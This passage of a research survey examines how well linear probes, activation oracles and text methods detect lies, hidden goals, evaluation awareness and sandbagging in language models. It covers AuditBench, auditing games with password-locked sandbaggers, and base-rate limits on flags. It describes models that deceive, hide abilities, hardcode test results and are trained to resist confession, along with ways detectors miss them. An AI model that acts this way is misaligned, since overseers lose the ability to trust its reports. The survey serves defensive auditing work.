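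Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to be better at detecting instructed lies in more capable models. Cooney and colleagues didn't test whether this also holds for lies that come from training. They conclude that current detectors can contribute to an audit but can't support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability".

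### Falsehoods on political topics

The lies of the organisms above may be easier or harder to detect than those of ordinary models, because researchers built the organisms for testing. Casademunt and colleagues instead studied falsehoods from ordinary open-weight models, which their Chinese developers had trained to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. These models often make false claims or refuse to answer, but they sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have at least some of the knowledge they withhold.

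On 90 such questions, the best simple detector used only text. It consisted of showing a model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asking whether the answer was accurate. The results came close to those of GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't have the same censorship. Probes did worse than this text method on Qwen3-32B and about equally well on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They also needed less compute, because the text method often requires the model to write a long assessment.

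The wording of the question mattered a great deal. When the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking directly whether its last response contained inaccurate or biased statements, it confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. A direct confession is therefore not always a good substitute for a probe, although the self-report logit worked well on the hidden-goal organisms.

Text methods could also recover the missing facts, which a lie score can't do. Ten ordinary answers per question from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking yielded 26% of the facts on a reference list. After the model was fine-tuned on examples of honesty about unrelated topics, its answers contained 73% of them. Fine-tuning requires the weights, but two simpler methods need only control over the prompt. One drops the chat format and has the model continue a plain document that introduces an "Unbiased AI". The other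 puts 16 truthful answers to other questions into the context. Both also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, although no method removed all the false answers.

*Telling FIBS* tested four probe designs on the same 90 questions, and all four had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The test included only answers that a judge model had rated clearly false or clearly truthful, which made the task easier.

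Probes could help here because an evaluator might have only censored models to use as judges, and these could miss the falsehoods. The earlier results weaken that argument, since Qwen3-32B judged its own answers nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Text methods are a good starting point for finding political falsehoods. Probes become attractive when there are too many answers for a model to assess in writing.

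### Recognising a test without mentioning it

A model can also leave something out without lying. Evaluators particularly want to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested, because if it does, it may behave differently than in ordinary use.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared six open-weight models' internal representations of being tested with their statements about it. For each model, which had between 7 and 49 billion parameters, they calculated a difference-of-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then used this direction to distinguish real users' messages from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

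In every model, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7. That is modest, and probably slightly inflated because the layer was chosen by its score on the test prompts. Users' messages and benchmark prompts also differ in style and subject, so a direction could partly separate them without representing anything about tests.

Heidari and colleagues had the models generate three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 3 for signs of test awareness. Depending on the model tested, 93.9% to 99.8% of answers scored zero, and no more than 0.2% showed explicit awareness.

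Together, these figures suggest that models often recognise tests without saying so, but only if the direction measures that recognition. If it did, prompts with more test-like readings should also lead to more mentions of a test, but the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value at any layer of any model. Random directions did about as well, and in four of the six models their best correlation was higher than the real direction's.

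The rarity of such mentions also limits how high this correlation can go. If a share p of answers has a non-zero rating and the rest have none, then even a perfect ordering gives a rank correlation of at most about

√(3p(1 − p))

For Qwen3-32B, p was about 5.3%, so the ceiling on the correlation is roughly 0.39 if each answer counts separately. The model's best observed correlation was 0.188, about half the ceiling, but random directions reached 0.134. For Nemotron3-49B, which almost never mentioned a test, the ceiling is only about 0.07. A low correlation was therefore unavoidable in some models and isn't strong evidence that the probe failed.

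Steering gave clearer evidence of a connection. Adding the direction to the hidden states of four models, to push them towards the "AI evaluator" side, raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points on the three-point scale. The direction can therefore influence whether a model talks about being tested. But the model may not have suspected a test beforehand, since a direction built from prompts about evaluators could just bring up the subject.

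The study shows that test prompts and ordinary messages produce different hidden states in these models, and that the models' outputs rarely mention tests. It provides little evidence that this probe can identify which prompts a model represents as tests.

### Whether auditors find more

Even an accurate probe may not help an auditor who would have found the problem without it. *Telling FIBS* (Parrack et al., 2025) found that probes were at least as effective as text monitors on many tasks, but that comparison doesn't show how much an auditor gains by using both. If a text monitor and a probe each catch 80% of lies, together they could catch anywhere from 80% (if they miss the same lies) to 100% (if they miss different ones). Using both may also produce more false alarms than using either alone.

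The strongest result in favour of probes comes from tests in *Telling FIBS* of agents that secretly carry out a side task. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of Qwen3.5-397B's harmful steps than a text monitor that couldn't see the agent's reasoning.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much different tools help an auditor find a model's hidden behaviour. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or making up citations. The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and change the model's instructions, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded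 if any of them was right. They ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which does not use hidden states, raised this to 58.0%. It removes the chat format and has the target model continue raw text from many different openings written by a second AI model. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. One makes the target write the user's next message, and the other supplies the opening words of the target's answers. When the agent had to write the openings itself, none of the three tools did better than chat alone.

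The five *white-box* tools, which read or change the model's internal values, helped with only some models. Two steered the model. One used sparse autoencoders to break hidden states into recognisable features, one used the logit lens to translate them into words, and one used *activation oracles*, language models trained to describe hidden states.

Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The researchers first trained it to have a behaviour, using either documents that described the behaviour or chat transcripts that demonstrated it. They then trained it not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers alone or a method that also penalised confessions.

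| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change from chat alone, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evasive examples | +6.7 |
| Transcripts | Evasive examples | within 1 point of zero |
| Documents | Evasive examples and penalties | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | Evasive examples and penalties | −3.8 |

White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. However, it found the behaviour in 15 with each of two text tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped there, but the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits with a tool that made the model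 write the user's messages. Those messages included claims to work at Anthropic, which pointed the agent to the behaviour.

Some tools produced useful evidence that didn't lead to a successful audit. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often didn't use a good tool. For instance, in two-thirds of the audits where it had the basic version of text completion, the agent never called it. Other tools gave false leads, such as steering a model towards honesty, which made it report faults it didn't have. The agent's overall success rate with this tool fell to 22.3%.

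The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might have inferred the cheating from these features, so the results reflect this agent's ability as much as the usefulness of the tools.

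AuditBench didn't include a lie-detecting probe, so it doesn't contradict the hidden-goal results. The tasks also differed. In the hidden-goal test, the question already named the goal and the probe only had to judge the denial, whereas the AuditBench agent had to work out what to ask about. Tools that made the model produce a lot of varied text were better for that. It is therefore reasonable to use text methods first to form a suspicion, then a probe or the self-report logit to test it, although neither study tried this combination.

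### When the model's maker is trying to deceive the auditor

A developer could also deliberately make a model look harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this with human auditors. *Sandbagging* means hiding an ability, for example by doing badly on a test for dangerous capabilities. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to identify which ones were sandbagging. Two models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to cause false alarms.

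The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Guessing at random would give two or three correct answers on average.

The sandbaggers were hard to detect from text because they had learned to copy a weaker model's answers, in some cases including its next-token probabilities. If the copying were perfect, no test of outputs without the password could distinguish a sandbagger from a model that was really weaker. Hidden states should be most useful in cases like this, and the probes correctly pointed to one sandbagger on many of the tests. But they also raised false alarms on harmless models with habits such as overusing double negatives, and the auditors found it hard to know which readings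 to trust.

In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example from a test restored every sandbagger's full performance on that test. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too.

The game had only one team of auditors and too few models to give reliable error rates for any method. Detection was also unusually hard because the first team trained the sandbaggers directly to underperform. Taylor and colleagues note that such models may have no clear concept of what they are doing, in which case a deception probe would have little to detect. For the short term, they recommend training a model on correct examples from the test before measuring its abilities, which can remove sandbagging even if nobody has detected it. Anyone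 with the weights of an open model can do this without reading its hidden states.

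## What a reading does not establish

A probe with a high AUROC shows that hidden states differ between two sets of texts. Evaluators usually want to claim more, such as that the model knew its answer was false or that a model with low readings is honest, but those claims need further evidence.

### Information the model may not use

A hidden state can contain information that has no effect on what the model does next. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, a guessing game in which the model has a secret word it must not say. The five secret words were "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". They then asked the models unrelated questions, such as "What is 15 times 27?", and trained linear probes to identify the secret word from the average hidden state of each answer.

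The probes chose among six options: the five words and the original model, which had no secret. They were right 98.3% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 17% for guessing, even though multiplying two numbers doesn't require the word "moon".

The probes may have recognised individual fine-tuned copies rather than the word itself. Each word had four copies, and answers from the same copy appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could have learned which word went with each copy, as Bersia and Gaintseva point out. Testing on a copy left out of the probe's training data would rule this out. They report that probes carried over between differently trained copies on prompts about the game, but that comparison did not include the unrelated questions.

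To find out whether the model uses a direction, an evaluator has to change the hidden states and see what happens to the output. One way is to remove the direction d, scaled to length one, from every hidden state:

h′ = h − (d · h) d

For h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 2.0. Subtracting 2.0d from h gives h′ = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a reading of zero. A hook can replace h with h′ while the model runs. If the model then behaves differently, and random changes of the same size have little effect, the model probably uses something along d.

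If intervening on a direction changes nothing, the conclusion is less clear. The model may hold the same information in other directions, or a later layer may recover it from earlier tokens. The best direction for detecting a property is also often not the best for steering, so a small effect may only mean that the evaluator intervened on the wrong direction.

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) notes that an internal feature could help cause a deceptive answer or be just a side product of it. A monitor can use a side product if it reliably appears whenever the model deceives. Someone who wants to explain the deception, or prevent it by editing the hidden states, needs to find its cause.

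### What the probe learns on its own

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its user may credit the model with some of what the probe itself learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a test for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible labels, from its vector in ELMo, an early language model.

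In a *control task*, every word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Cat" might be labelled a verb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so the probe has to identify the word from its vector and memorise the label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
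|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gained only 0.1 points on the real labels but was much better at memorising random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the network to ten units barely lowered its accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, didn't reliably help.

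Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because they can recognise individual words more easily there.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents the method as a baseline for probes in AI safety and describes it as assigning random labels to inputs. If the inputs to a lie detector are single texts, each with its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new texts, however much it can memorise. A closer equivalent of the original design would give each topic or scenario one random label and test the probe on new texts about the same topics or scenarios. A high score would show that a probe of this kind can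 do well by recognising scenarios from its training data.

Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe's accuracy comes entirely from the probe itself. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights instead of a trained one. Selectivity therefore also depends on how easily a probe can recognise words from the model's vectors. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task may be rather trivial and unlike natural language, since it removes the ambiguity of words that can be several parts of speech.

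A difference-of-means probe can memorise less of its training data, but on some data almost any direction looks informative. An evaluator can check this by calculating the AUROC of, say, 1,000 random directions. Suppose the two class averages are two standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If the texts vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions, the separation along a random direction is typically 1/√4,096, or 1/64, as large, which gives an AUROC of about 0.51.

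If nearly all the variation is spread over ten dimensions, a random direction typically keeps 1/√10 of the separation, and its AUROC is about 0.67. A probe that scores 0.70 on such data is only slightly better than a typical random direction. This is why the random-direction comparison mattered in Heidari and colleagues' study of test awareness, where random directions predicted the models' remarks about being tested roughly as well as the real direction did.

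### Wording, fiction and role-play

Hidden states contain information about the words in a text, so a probe that reads them may still learn no more than a text classifier would. The lie detector of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues may partly have this problem. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a summary on the Alignment Forum, reports that the detector fired far less on everyday answers unrelated to deception. The researchers take this as a sign that it may partly detect "deception-related" text rather than deceptive text. If so, an honest answer in a conversation about fraud could set it off.

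*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* cites similar failures. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to detect true statements misclassified negated versions of their training statements. Levy found that a supposed lie detector was better described as distinguishing recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

The general-purpose probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In one role-play, the model is a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the model answers truthfully. The general probe flagged this answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about outright lies correctly did not flag it. According to the paper, this may be because the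 general probe treats the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

The honest texts in a test should therefore include some such as a truthful account of a fraud or a spokesperson's admission of fault. Another check is to train a classifier on the words alone. If it separates the test texts as well as the probe does, the test gives no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond the wording. Such a classifier cannot separate the denials in *Telling FIBS*, which are identical by design.

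### General and targeted probes

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* concludes that evaluators should decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. The researchers wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. They used these and other instructions to train probes on Gemma-2-9B, then tested the probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Average AUROC |
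|---|---|
| General probe with the usual instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

The last figure is too optimistic because the researchers chose those probes using the test data. So they also chose a probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, where it came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance. They then generated new test data for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the general one on 12 and ranked among the top three on eight.

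Knowing the kind of deception in advance helps detection, but the 16 probes don't detect 16 distinct kinds. Those for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, white lies and two other kinds gave strongly correlated scores (0.84 to 0.97). The gains also varied by dataset. For lies about known facts in the MASK benchmark, the best probe raised the AUROC from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697. On one dataset of explicitly prompted lies, the general probe already scored 0.984, leaving little room for improvement.

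*Telling FIBS* suggests that a broad probe can work if it has enough varied training data. Its training set covers 28 families of falsehoods, while *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* used about 200 short facts per probe. The FIBS probes were still improving at detecting sabotage by AI agents when the training data ran out at about 153,000 examples.

Even so, these probes needed some targeting. The researchers inserted a question after each of the agent's actions and read the hidden states at its answer. In one set of tasks, they could ask whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested. In another set, with much longer episodes, questions without enough detail caused false alarms, so they asked about actions towards "a hidden side task". An evaluator without a particular threat in mind can't narrow the question like this.

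### When a tool finds nothing

A low reading can mean that a property is absent or that the tool can't detect it. Bersia and Gaintseva could tell these apart because they knew which word each of their models was hiding. Their main experiment tested *activation oracles*, tools that describe hidden states in words, which AuditBench also used.

An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" At layer 18, the software adds one recorded hidden state to the oracle's own vector at each placeholder. The oracle learns to describe what the added vectors contain by training on many examples with known answers. An auditor can then ask it new questions without training a probe for each one.

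An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word exactly in 94% of cases when it read the models with the purest Taboo training. These models gave hints about the word but avoided saying it. Oracles trained on the model under investigation did worse, although an auditor might expect them to do better. They named the word in only 35% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret word.

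The blind spot was specific to the word. When a model had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

The oracle still had the information. When the oracle read the hint-giving answers, a linear probe on its hidden states at layer 33 identified the secret word with about 93% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 made the right word more likely again. So the oracle had apparently learned not to report the word. It may have learned to ignore the word because it was in the background of every training example, whatever the question, but the experiment didn't test this.

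All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse requests for the word, and they differed less from one another. The study also covers only one base model and five words. Still, an auditor shouldn't rely on an oracle trained only on the suspect model. A sensible precaution is to plant a known secret in a copy of the model and check that the tool finds it.

Probes need the same kind of check, because the value of a negative reading depends on the recall in that situation. A negative reading multiplies the odds that an answer is a lie by

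(1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate)

A negative reading multiplies the prior odds by (1 − recall)/(1 − false positive rate). With a recall of 94% and a false positive rate of 3%, this factor is 0.06/0.97, so the odds fall to about one-sixteenth of their prior value. But in *Telling FIBS*, recall and the false positive rate were both 2% for the model that denied promoting a fictional cloud provider to free-tier users. The factor is then 0.98/0.98 = 1, so a negative reading provides no information.

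Some kinds of deception may have no common internal sign. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks. It may find each one by searching through possible moves, without any internal feature that represents them. A model might similarly deceive people often without entering any one state that a probe could learn to detect. Developers can also train models in ways that make readings of their hidden states fail.

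### What "believes" and "deceives" can mean

Measuring a lie detector's error rate requires correctly labelled test answers. Smith and colleagues argue that such labelling is very difficult for *strategic deception*, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. The label is a claim about what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and researchers can't observe either directly.

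They compare the problem with research on animals. A dog may whine as if it needs the toilet and then play in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably following a trained response, not trying to make Alice believe anything. A probe that detects such habits may miss planned deception, and vice versa.

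Role-play also makes the labels uncertain. In a MASK scenario, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents, and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as a novelist might. MASK would label the answer dishonest, even though a novelist who writes a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader.

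A prompt may sometimes change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen and found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise, whereas in the MASK scenarios, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always worked. They conclude that the Qwen instruction seems to have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was false but not a lie.

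"Believes" here has the practical meaning that Smith and colleagues take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A model has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does. A model can meet this definition without being conscious or storing the belief in a particular place. Showing that it has a belief requires tests in several situations, because a model's beliefs change with context far more than a person's do.

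*Telling FIBS* avoids the question of intent by looking only for statements that the model believes to be false. It accepts any of three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- **The conversation.** A tool reports that a test failed, for example, and the model then says it passed.
- **Answers without pressure.** The model gives one answer in a neutral setting and another when something in the prompt pushes it to.
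- **Training.** The model could have done well on its training data only by learning that the statement is true.

These rules make labelling easier, but they leave out true but misleading statements. The second rule also assumes that the pressure changed only the answer, which may be wrong if a prompt can change a belief. And a model trained to deny a belief may not hold that belief, as Cooney and colleagues found when they examined earlier model organisms.

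To show that a model holds a belief it denies, researchers need some setting in which it reveals that belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that this limits their test cases to lies that are detectable somewhere. A model that never revealed its belief would not be in the test set, so the measured error rates don't cover it.

Wrong labels can make the worse detector look better. Suppose a test has 100 answers labelled deceptive, but 30 of them are fiction. A perfect detector would flag the other 70 and get a recall of 70%, while a probe that responds to dramatic scenarios might flag all 100 and get a recall of 100%. The evaluator can reduce this risk by reporting what the labels record, for instance that the model contradicted an answer it had given ten times out of ten without pressure. Other people can check that claim, whereas "the model was deceptive" depends on an interpretation.

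### How many flags are right

Even with perfect labels and a good probe, most flags can be wrong if lies are rare. On the identical denials in *Telling FIBS*, the probe had 94% recall and a 3% false positive rate. If an evaluator screened 10,000 answers, 1% of them lies, a probe with those rates would flag 94 of the 100 lies and 297 of the 9,900 honest answers. Only 94 of the 391 flags, or 24%, would be correct.

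In general, if p is the share of lies,

share of flags that are right = recall × p / (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

The same probe gives very different results depending on how common lies are:

| Lies among 10,000 answers | Lies caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 940 | 270 | 78% |
| 100 | 94 | 297 | 24% |
| 10 | 9 | 300 | 3% |

With 100 lies, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.95% for half the flags to be right. The probe is still useful for choosing what to read, because the 391 flagged answers contain 94 lies, while 391 answers picked at random would contain about four.

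A second detector can remove many false alarms if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it also flags 88 of the 94 lies and about nine of the 297 false alarms, so 91% of the remaining flags are right. But if both detectors respond to the same wording and the second therefore repeats half of the false alarms, about 153 false alarms remain and only 37% of the flags are right. A check that doesn't use hidden states, such as comparing the answer with a reliable source, is less likely to repeat the probe's mistakes.

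The evaluator also can't conclude from the number of flags alone that any of the answers were lies. If the false positive rate on these answers were 3.9% instead of 3%, a batch of 10,000 honest answers would produce 390 flags, almost the same number as before. Longer conversations or an updated checkpoint could easily cause that increase. To detect it, the evaluator has to measure the false positive rate on answers from the same source that someone has independently confirmed are honest. With 1,000 such answers, a true rate of 3% would typically give between 20 and 40 false alarms, and a rate of 3.9% would give about 39, so telling the two rates apart reliably takes several thousand answers.
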